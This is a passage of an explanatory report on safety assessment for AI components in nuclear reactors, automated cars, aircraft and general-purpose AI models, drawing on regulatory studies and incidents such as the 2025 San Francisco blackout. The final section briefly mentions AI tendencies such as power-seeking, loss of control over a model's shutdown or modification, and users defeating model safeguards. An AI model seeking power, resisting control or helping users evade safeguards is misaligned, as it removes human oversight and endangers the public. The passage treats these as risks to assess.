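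Wrong outputs can also be hard to notice. An alarm can sound when a valve sticks, because its position no longer matches the command. But if the learned component wrongly commands the valve to close and it closes, the position and command match, so that alarm would not sound. Some networks give a confidence score with an answer, but the score can be high even when the answer is wrong.

A component that worked well at first can perform worse over time even if nobody alters it. In *data drift*, the plant changes until the training data no longer represent it, perhaps because deposits have built up in the steam generator or engineers have replaced some sensors. In *model drift*, the model no longer matches the physical process it is meant to represent. Retraining can help with both, but the three regulators warn that it may introduce new errors.

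Corrupted sensor data can mislead any controller. If the water-level sensor in the invented plant stuck at a high reading, a conventional controller would cut the flow too. Engineers could calculate the size of the cut from that controller's equations, but for a network with 20 inputs they would have to find it largely by trial. An attacker could also choose the false readings that produce the worst response. In May 2026 the NRC sought a contractor to study the cybersecurity risks of AI in reactors and find gaps in its existing guide. The contract has a ceiling of $250,000, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*.

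Operators should catch some of these errors, but they may get worse at it if the component is nearly always right. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional control circuits and recognise when one misbehaves, which they can't do with a neural network. They may distrust the network and override good decisions, or rely on it so heavily that they stop checking. Over-reliance is a problem for the safety analysis because the event tree may include actions the operators have to take. In the invented plant, they have to find water elsewhere if the backup pumps fail, and they may be slower to do so after years of watching the component run the feedwater system. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could also erode the skills of regulators and researchers.

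### The NRC's gap study

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its rules could cope with AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, did the work and reported in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute concentrated on the NRC's regulatory guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. It asked of each guide whether its scope left room for AI, whether it was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave reviewers adequate help in evaluating AI. It found potential gaps in 71 of more than 500 guides and sorted them into eight categories:

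| Category | What the guides leave unclear |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Whether AI may do a task that the text assumes a person will do |
| Special computations | How to evaluate a calculation that uses AI |
| Tests before and during start-up | What extra tests an AI system needs |
| Habitability | Whether to protect equipment rather than people if a plant runs itself |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Whether AI may take over routine checks |
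| Safety-related software | What to add for AI to guides that are otherwise adequate |
| Radiation safety support | Whether AI may do work reserved for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | What operators must still learn, and when AI should hand control back |

Most of these categories concern work that AI might take over from people, and the category with the most guides is periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. The regulations rarely conflict with AI, since most require an action without specifying that a person must perform it. They also tend not to specify a method of calculation. The exceptions are models of emergency core cooling and of how well metal resists cracking, which must be based on physics.

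A guide can be flexible enough to allow AI without helping a reviewer find out how the AI might fail. The institute therefore suggested new general guides on problems common to many uses of AI. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists the proposed subjects as data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of AI-based calculations and predictions. The institute also recommended a pilot programme and a look at what other federal agencies were doing.

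Rare events are difficult to test with the standard method in machine learning, which is to set aside part of the data and check that the model does about as well on it as on the rest. If 10,000 records include only two heater failures, the set-aside part may contain neither. A component that got only those two wrong would still be right 99.98% of the time. Engineers have to create the rare cases deliberately, so they need to know which ones to create.

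Fail-safe design depends less on predicting the input. The institute wanted systems that detect anomalous outputs and inputs very different from the training data, and that stop errors from spreading. In the invented plant, a simple program could hand over to a conventional controller whenever a sensor reading fell outside its range in the training data. That would catch very cold feedwater if the training data contained none, but it would miss an unfamiliar combination of readings that were each within range. A stricter check would catch more of these combinations but cause more unnecessary handovers, and a handover during a disturbance is itself an event that needs analysis. Catching the slow swing in feedwater flow would take a separate check on how far and how often the flow changes.

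### From the study to guidance

The NRC set up a working group to respond to the study. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, presented its conclusions in September 2025. The group had discussed nine options and preferred five: a technical report, a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a staff desk guide, and a universal regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on standards from professional bodies, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. It based these preferences on the known uses of AI in the industry and the maturity of the technology.

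None of the five preferred documents would bind applicants as a regulation does, though it is reasonable to avoid writing detailed regulations for a technology that may change before they take effect. Dennis also said that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to assess completeness. He probably meant whether an application contains everything it should, which would include its list of failures. He reported that early meetings and shared drafts had helped.

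The NRC has also been working with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories to prepare and evaluate a mock submission for a safety use of machine learning (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The team chose equipment monitoring as its example and presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agendas in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. In slides from that May, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) described a graded approach to such monitoring, in which scrutiny depends partly on how important the monitored equipment is to safety.

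The agency's AI workshop on 15 September 2026, nearly two years after the gap study, seems to have settled little about AI in nuclear plants. The programme listed progress updates on regulatory questions, but FedScoop reported mostly on how the NRC's own staff use AI. Carusone, the chief AI officer, said the agency was evaluating where its regulatory approaches might need to change. The agency planned to release an updated AI strategy within months. FedScoop mentioned no decision on any of the working group's options.

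### What regulators say the evidence can show

The American, British and Canadian regulators wrote in their 2024 paper that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also thought that most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. The paper sets no requirements and isn't formal guidance, but it comes from the agencies that would review an application.

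The regulators mainly suggest relying on the equipment around the AI. Conventional systems can restrict what the AI receives and what it may command. If every permitted output is safe, it matters much less why the AI chose the wrong one. The mechanical stop that keeps the invented plant's feedwater valve partly open works this way. The regulators also warn that AI would be very hard to justify in some applications because the consequences of failure are so severe.

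They classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. A tool that helps people design a safety system could make a serious mistake, but people have time to check its work. An AI-based control or protection algorithm may act before anyone can check it, so it must either work properly or have more robust equipment as a backup.

AI can affect safety even when its own failure looks minor. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine, so the turbine trips more often and the reactor has to shut down more often. Suppose turbine trips at the invented plant rise from one a year to three, and the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. The frequency of a turbine trip without a reactor shutdown then rises from 0.001 to 0.003 per year, even though the AI has no connection to the reactor's controls.

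The earlier study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation found that the British regulator's safety assessment principles were strong, but that the guidance on applying them would need interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI. The study mostly assumed that systems would stop learning before installation, which is the easier case.

### Where the AI is, and how much depends on it

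Bye proposes starting the analysis by asking whether the AI is inside the *control loop*, the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. Human operators are part of this loop. A tool that plans maintenance or searches old incident reports is outside it, and engineers have time to consider the results. A tool that helps operators diagnose a fault is inside it, as the search tool would be if it began giving live advice to the control room.

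Bye concludes that AI shouldn't operate in the loop or on safety systems without human oversight and control. As an example of what might be acceptable, Bye cites a learned controller that the chemical industry tried on a tank whose level a conventional controller couldn't manage. It worked perfectly once trained. Bye thinks engineers might trust something similar in a nuclear plant if they confined it to limited inputs and outputs, tested it for that use, and had safety systems ready in case it failed.

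The size of the component explains much of the apparent conflict between this confidence in testing and the three regulators' views. A controller with two inputs, each with 100 possible values, has only 10,000 combinations, and engineers could test them all. They couldn't test every combination for a controller with 20 sensors, or for one whose output also depends on hours of past readings.

Bye's criterion is useful because engineers can often apply it before they know how the AI might fail. It works less well when harm crosses the boundary, as in the turbine example. Bye acknowledges that poor maintenance can leave hidden faults that only matter later. Bye also asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight, a fair question about an operator supervising a neural network.

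How much the plant relies on the AI may matter more. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that raised this issue. Regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. If the plant keeps its ordinary alarms and uses the AI as an extra warning, a missed anomaly leaves it no worse off than before. The participants also considered using the AI to justify running closer to the plant's limits, where a missed anomaly would be more dangerous because the plant would have less margin for error.

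For high-stakes uses like this, the participants wanted to keep several diverse barriers, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They concluded that explainable output wouldn't be enough on its own and suggested tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. The exercise consisted of discussions at two workshops, so it is better evidence of what experts would demand than of how well such a system would work.

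### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers its framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas, according to its *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, updated in November 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI of any kind.) Dennis called the regulations "fairly flexible enough" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

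Steve Saunders finds this position absurd. In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece for Fierce Network, he complains that four American reactors already use AI in live operation, and that the NRC claims its rules are sufficient while admitting that it has none specifically for AI. The NRC's two statements are compatible, since a general rule can cover equipment it doesn't mention. Saunders also groups together very different uses, including predictive maintenance, fuel planning and core temperature monitoring. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* points out that the applicable regulations depend on how AI is used, so a single judgement about all of these uses has little value.

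For the feedwater component in the invented plant, the NRC is probably right. The applicant can assume the component does the worst thing the valve allows and show that the shutdown system and backup pumps still protect the fuel. This doesn't require a failure rate for the component. But the applicant has to identify the worst thing, and a badly timed series of valve movements could be worse than closing the valve.

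This approach stops working when the applicant wants credit for the component working properly. The applicant might propose to remove a backup pump because the component keeps the water level so steady, or to let a neural network decide when to drop the control rods. A reviewer would then need to know how often the component fails, but according to a paper issued under the NRC's name, no method can provide that number. Compliance with existing software quality rules can show that the developers worked carefully, but they can still produce a network that gives a wrong answer for an input between two test cases.

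For uses like these, the critics are right that something is missing, mainly a method of measuring reliability. A new regulation couldn't supply that method, but it could forbid such uses until one exists. The present approach instead leaves the decision to reviewers in each case.

At an NRC workshop in September 2024, companies asked for regulatory sandboxes where they and the agency could work through safety-related uses of AI together (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). Without a sandbox or new guidance, the first applicant to seek credit for a learned component will probably have to work out with its reviewers, during the application, what counts as a complete list of the component's failures.

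## Operating limits and test scenarios for cars and aircraft

The feedwater component in the invented reactor stays in one plant, connected to the same sensors, while a car can meet almost anything on the road, so nobody could list everything that might go wrong. Makers of automated cars shorten the list by limiting where and when the system may drive. These limits form its *operating envelope*, which the car industry calls the *operational design domain*. An envelope might include mapped city streets at up to 45 miles per hour and exclude snow.

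Suppose a developer sorts driving conditions into four kinds of road, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four bands of speed. That gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations to analyse. If the car may drive only on city streets, in dry weather or light rain, in any light and in the two lowest speed bands, 1 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 remain. Hazards that can't occur in those 12 need no analysis, provided the car detects when it is leaving those conditions and can then do something safe. If it fails to detect falling snow, for example, it could end up driving in conditions that nobody analysed.

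The learned component in the invented reactor would also have operating limits if a conventional controller took over whenever the feedwater was too cold. Engineers would then analyse a faulty thermometer or a badly timed handover, which they know how to do, instead of the component's response to cold water.

Companies usually start with narrow operating limits and widen them. California's Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, asked whether a company should file a new attestation after certain changes, such as adding freeways. The attestation was meant to ensure that a fleet had driven in California before it carried passengers. Waymo (2026), which runs the largest American robotaxi service, replied that companies with experience on the road shouldn't have to file it again. But years on city streets are weak evidence of how a fleet will perform on freeways,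 for the same reason that a feedwater component's record at one plant is weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, an older standard for cars, covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera might fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard's term for freedom from unreasonable risk of this kind is *safety of the intended functionality*.

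ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers know that the system handles it badly | Developers have shown that the system copes |
| **Unknown** | The system would handle it badly, but nobody has found out | The system would cope, but nobody has checked |

Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or by excluding the scenario from the envelope. They search for unknown ones by driving test cars on public roads, studying accident records, and varying the details of simulated scenes, such as the angle of the sun or the speed of a pedestrian. If a test car brakes hard for steam rising from a manhole, that scenario becomes known but is still hazardous. It becomes known and not hazardous once the developers have changed the software and shown that the car drives past steam safely.

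Testing is supposed to shrink the unknown hazardous area until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can measure that area directly, so developers judge it partly by how often testing still finds something new. A falling discovery rate is encouraging, but it could also mean that the test cars keep driving the same streets. Ruling out rare hazards also takes an enormous number of miles.

### What the UN rules require

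UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. It allows them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. These limits are narrow enough that the regulation's guidance can concentrate on three critical traffic scenarios: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves out of the lane to reveal something slower, or the car ahead brakes. At lower speeds, the system must also avoid a pedestrian crossing in front of it, even though the roads ban pedestrians.

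The system only has to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented, and the guidance includes a model of such a driver. In the model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a car cutting in is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking force then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the force of gravity.

Suppose that the automated car is going 10 metres per second faster than the car cutting in. Before braking starts, the gap shrinks by

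10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 metres,

and it shrinks by about another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. The careful driver therefore needs about 21 metres. If the gap was 25 metres when the danger became visible, the automated car must avoid the collision. If it was 15, the model driver would have crashed too, so the collision doesn't count as preventable.

This benchmark gives testers a clear pass mark that doesn't depend on how the software works. It is less useful outside the modelled scenarios, because no equation describes how a careful driver interprets a police officer's hand signals. The Council of the EU also listed the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2026.

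On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal for this regulation, Regulation 185, lists passenger and goods vehicles of every size and some light four-wheelers. Manufacturers must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must run a *safety management system*, an organised process for finding and controlling dangers throughout the system's life. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must use credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and that monitoring continues after deployment.

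The new approach is probably unavoidable, since no short list of scenarios could suit both a city bus and a motorway lorry. But it lets the manufacturer choose more of the scenarios and gives the approving authority more to check. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) stresses the benefit of a shared validation method over separate national ones. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, was more reserved. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

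### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars also sometimes send a request to a person in a remote office to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early days, which had worked during smaller power cuts.

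The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the emergency services as well. Together with Waymo's filing to the same regulator, it gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
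| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
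| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under California's definition. Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, and thought it had missed many because its staff were busy.

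The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been more than four successful crossings for each stop. A test of one car at one junction would probably have revealed nothing alarming.

The problem was the number of cars that needed help at once. Suppose each of 800 cars spends 1% of an ordinary day waiting for an answer, so that eight are waiting on average. If they wait independently, the chance that more than 30 are waiting at a given moment is below one in a billion. A power cut removes that independence because it makes hundreds of cars reach junctions with no working traffic lights at the same time.

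Long delays can build up when requests only modestly exceed what staff can handle. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 were on duty and each answer took a minute, they could handle 70 requests a minute. If 80 arrived each minute, 150 cars would be waiting after a quarter of an hour, and the next car in the queue would wait just over two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage. Stopped cars would then block junctions and slow everyone else. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning such requests were inadequate.

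Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge", but the city said it was foreseeable because blackouts and earthquakes are certain to happen in San Francisco. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's emergency hotline without getting an effective response. In December they made 31 calls, and one member of staff was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety quoted in Fortune, blamed the management of the operation more than the cars' software. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants. People outside the company therefore knew that a citywide blackout was a hazard. Waymo had prepared each car for a dark junction but had not prepared its support system for many cars needing help at once.

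Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At a hearing in March 2026, the company described better training for its hotline staff and a way of ranking problems by urgency, but SFCTA noted that Waymo wouldn't disclose how many remote operators it has per car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had withheld the stoppage figures as trade secrets at a January hearing. Waymo released them three weeks later.

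These changes should help in another blackout, but a car that misjudges a dark junction is now less likely to have a person checking its decision. The changes may do little about other shared causes of failure. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in heavy traffic and had to be towed, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. An alert for dark signals would not have caught that. San Francisco has asked regulators for broader emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies test with the city. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued that regulators should also control how companies use remote assistance.

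### How aircraft rules treat failures

Airliner rules start from the effect of a failure and work back to its causes. The main American rule on aircraft systems is 14 CFR 25.1309. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, such as showing the pilots their speed, and ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong without warning. Each answer is a *failure condition*, and its severity determines how rare it must be. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopaedia article on the official guidance, sets out the scale, to which the table adds the usual figure for hazardous conditions:

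| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly less safety, and the crew copes easily | May be probable |
| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion |

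The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. When regulators developed the target, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions:

0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour.

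The target therefore depends on a guess about how many catastrophic conditions an aircraft has. If it had 300, each could meet the target and their combined probability would still be three times too high.

The regulation also defines these categories in words, and the Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has separate sections for the verbal and numerical terms. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, an *extremely improbable* condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the total life of all aircraft of a type. If a type has 2,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 120 million hours, a single catastrophic condition at the limit would occur 0.12 times on average. Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a *remote* condition as one that may occur several times across a number of aircraft of the type.

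The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A designer who could prove that a part fails only once in ten billion hours would still need a second line of protection. In its 2022 proposal for the present rule, the FAA defined a single failure to include any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent, such as those with a common cause. By that definition, the loss of hundreds of traffic lights in San Francisco would count as one failure. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), also covers a hidden failure that leaves an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe.

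This approach depends on engineers judging severity correctly, which they failed to do with the Boeing 737 MAX. It also works best for parts that wear out or break. Engineers don't usually assign a failure rate to conventional software. They apply stricter development rules to software whose failure would be more serious, including tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out and testing that code thoroughly. Tracing is difficult with a neural network because a behaviour such as recognising the runway in fog is spread over a large set of numbers derived from the training data, and no line of code corresponds to it.

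### What the aviation proposals add

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt that framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The work responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* says the work builds on an earlier EASA paper about machine learning at the same two levels.

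A 2026 EASA paper describes the evidence that developers would need. They would have to show that the system works safely within its "declared operational domain", or operating envelope, test how it responds to disturbed inputs, monitor its performance and control any changes to it. The data requirements probably add the most to the older rules. Developers would have to show that they collected and labelled the data properly and that the data represent the conditions of use. Otherwise, a system approved for landings in rain could have been trained almost entirely on data from sunny days.

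The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) gives direction but imposes no requirements. It distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning. Its reason is that engineers can test a fixed version and control its updates, while a system that keeps learning may behave differently after approval. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and building on existing aviation standards. Neither agency's approach provides a way to prove that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours.

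Designers can avoid needing that proof by arranging the system differently. Suppose that a learned component guides an invented aircraft to the runway using a camera, and a separate radio system cancels the landing if the two disagree. If the camera system goes dangerously wrong once in 10,000 hours, and the radio check misses such an error once in 100,000 times, the combined frequency is

0.0001 × 0.00001 = 0.000000001 per hour.

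The learned component now only needs to keep dangerous errors below one per 10,000 hours, and about 30,000 hours of representative flying without such an error could support that claim. Testing for a rate of one per billion hours would take about three billion hours. Using three copies of the same network would not lower the requirement for each one, because all three would misread the same image in the same way.

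### Detecting the edge of the envelope

The main objection to operating envelopes is that they replace the problem of handling a hazard with the problem of detecting it. If floods are outside the envelope, the developer no longer has to show that the car drives well in a flood, but does have to show that it recognises one. If the same learned component does both jobs, whatever makes it drive badly in a flood may also stop it from recognising the flood.

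Recent experience in California supports the objection. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in California. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that similar incidents had occurred in May, and Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the latest ones. The company had known about the hazard for months and had already tried to correct it. It hardly mattered whether the envelope included construction zones, because the cars couldn't reliably tell when they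 were in one.

Even a good detector may miss too many departures from the operating envelope in a large fleet. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, about 11 million hours a year in total, and each car leaves its envelope once in 1,000 hours. That makes about 11,000 departures a year, of which a detector that catches 99% would miss about 110.

Some operating limits are easy to detect. A car can compare its position with a map, and a controller can read a thermometer, without relying on a neural network. Developers can therefore base the limits on conditions they can measure reliably, and leave a margin. For instance, they could ban driving whenever the forecast includes heavy rain, instead of relying on each car to recognise a flooded street. This approach leads to some unnecessary cancellations, and it doesn't work for temporary roadworks that nobody has put on a map.

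Information from outside the car can help with operating limits that its own sensors may miss. Road authorities know about many closures before a car reaches them, and Waymo's new way of marking a blackout also relies on advance information. An outside source is also less likely to fail for the same reason as the car's cameras. It is particularly useful when no single car can detect that a limit has been reached. In the December 2025 blackout, each Waymo car correctly recognised a dark junction, which it was designed to handle, but the situation across the fleet was far beyond what the support staff could manage.

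Recognising that something is wrong is easier than working out the right response. A detector can flag an image as unlike the training data without knowing why it differs, but a car or aircraft that has detected the edge of its operating limits still needs a safe state it can reach from there. Smith has argued for four years that simply stopping shouldn't always count as a safe state, because a car standing in a busy lane creates a new danger. Regulation 157 gives the human driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its emergency stop. An airliner on final approach covers about 700 metres in ten seconds and can't stop in the air, so the system has to detect the edge early enough for the pilots to land by other means or climb away.

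## Risk scenarios for general-purpose AI models

A robotaxi maker can exclude snow from the conditions in which its cars operate, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can exclude very few uses. One customer may use the model to draft a letter while another uses it to search a hospital's software for security flaws, and the developer often can't tell whether the second customer works for the hospital or wants to steal from it.

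It is hard to say what would count as a failure when a model has no stated use. Engineers found initiating events for the invented reactor by asking how each part might fail to do its job, and the feedwater component has a clear job. But a model that writes working attack code for a criminal has done exactly what its user asked. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as covering deployment "in a given context", and a general-purpose model has no such context.

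Lawmakers and developers have tried three substitutes for a design basis: a legal duty to address foreseeable risks, written scenarios of how harm might occur, and thresholds for what a model can do.

### Foreseeable risks in the AI Act

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the EU's AI Act defines "high-risk" systems mainly by their intended uses and predictable misuses in areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act uses the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* for use outside the intended purpose that could result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications can work through the ways an employer might misuse it.

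That method needs an intended purpose, so the Act instead regulates the most capable general-purpose models by their capabilities. It requires their developers to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, which comes specifically from a model's most powerful capabilities, can spread widely, and has actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

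"Reasonably foreseeable" has no numerical threshold, just as "credible" had none for the early reactor regulators. It is arguably stricter in one way, because lawyers usually judge foreseeability by what a competent developer would have expected, so a company can't excuse itself by showing that nobody on its staff thought of the danger. But people often argue about foreseeability only after the harm, when almost anything looks predictable. Waymo and San Francisco disagreed in this way about the 2025 blackout.

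What is foreseeable also changes over time. Once a researcher publishes a new way of misusing a model, every developer can foresee it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also has developers extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. A developer therefore has to consider what people might do with the model next year as well as what they do with it now.

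### Writing scenarios under the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act by other means. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the chapter's text.

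A developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. For each risk, it considers how fast the harm could unfold and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers possible sources of the risk, using an open-ended list of 14 capabilities, ten tendencies such as seeking power, and 13 other factors such as how many people use the model.

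Four risks go on the list whatever this search finds:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Like the NRC staff's blank-sheet method, the Code's process includes an open search. But "society as a whole" is so broad that it gives a developer little guidance on where to look. The four named risks are specific, so most of the effort will probably go into them.

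The developer then writes *systemic-risk scenarios*, which describe how each risk might materialise. The Code covers this step in one sentence, which requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". It has no equivalent of the NRC staff's rule that every path through an event tree must go into a category. One scenario might be that a criminal group with little expertise uses a model to find an unknown flaw in the control software of several water companies, and then shuts off the supply.

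To analyse this scenario, the developer gathers information from outside the model, such as how often criminals already attack water companies. It tests how well the model finds such flaws and runs some open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It then traces the steps from the model to the harm and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".

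Suppose that 20 groups try this each year, that the safeguards fail to stop one group in 100, and that one in ten of the groups that get help carries out the attack. The expected frequency is

20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 per year,

or once in 50 years. The multiplication is the same as for the invented reactor, but the numbers are much less stable. A feedwater valve doesn't close more often because the shutdown system has a weakness. Criminals do try more often when they hear of one. If somebody publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards half the time, and ten times as many groups try it, the frequency becomes

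200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 per year.

The model is the same as before, but the estimate has risen by a factor of 500.

Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must divide each of the four named risks into measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

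The developer justifies its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is the closest the Code comes to an operating envelope. A developer might write that its justification assumes no other company sells a tool for removing the model's safeguards. If such a tool appears, the developer must update the report. Because these assumptions concern the outside world, the developer can't turn them into operating rules as a reactor operator can, and can only monitor whether they still hold.

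### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

Developers were using capability thresholds before the Code existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" one could introduce a new one without precedent. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

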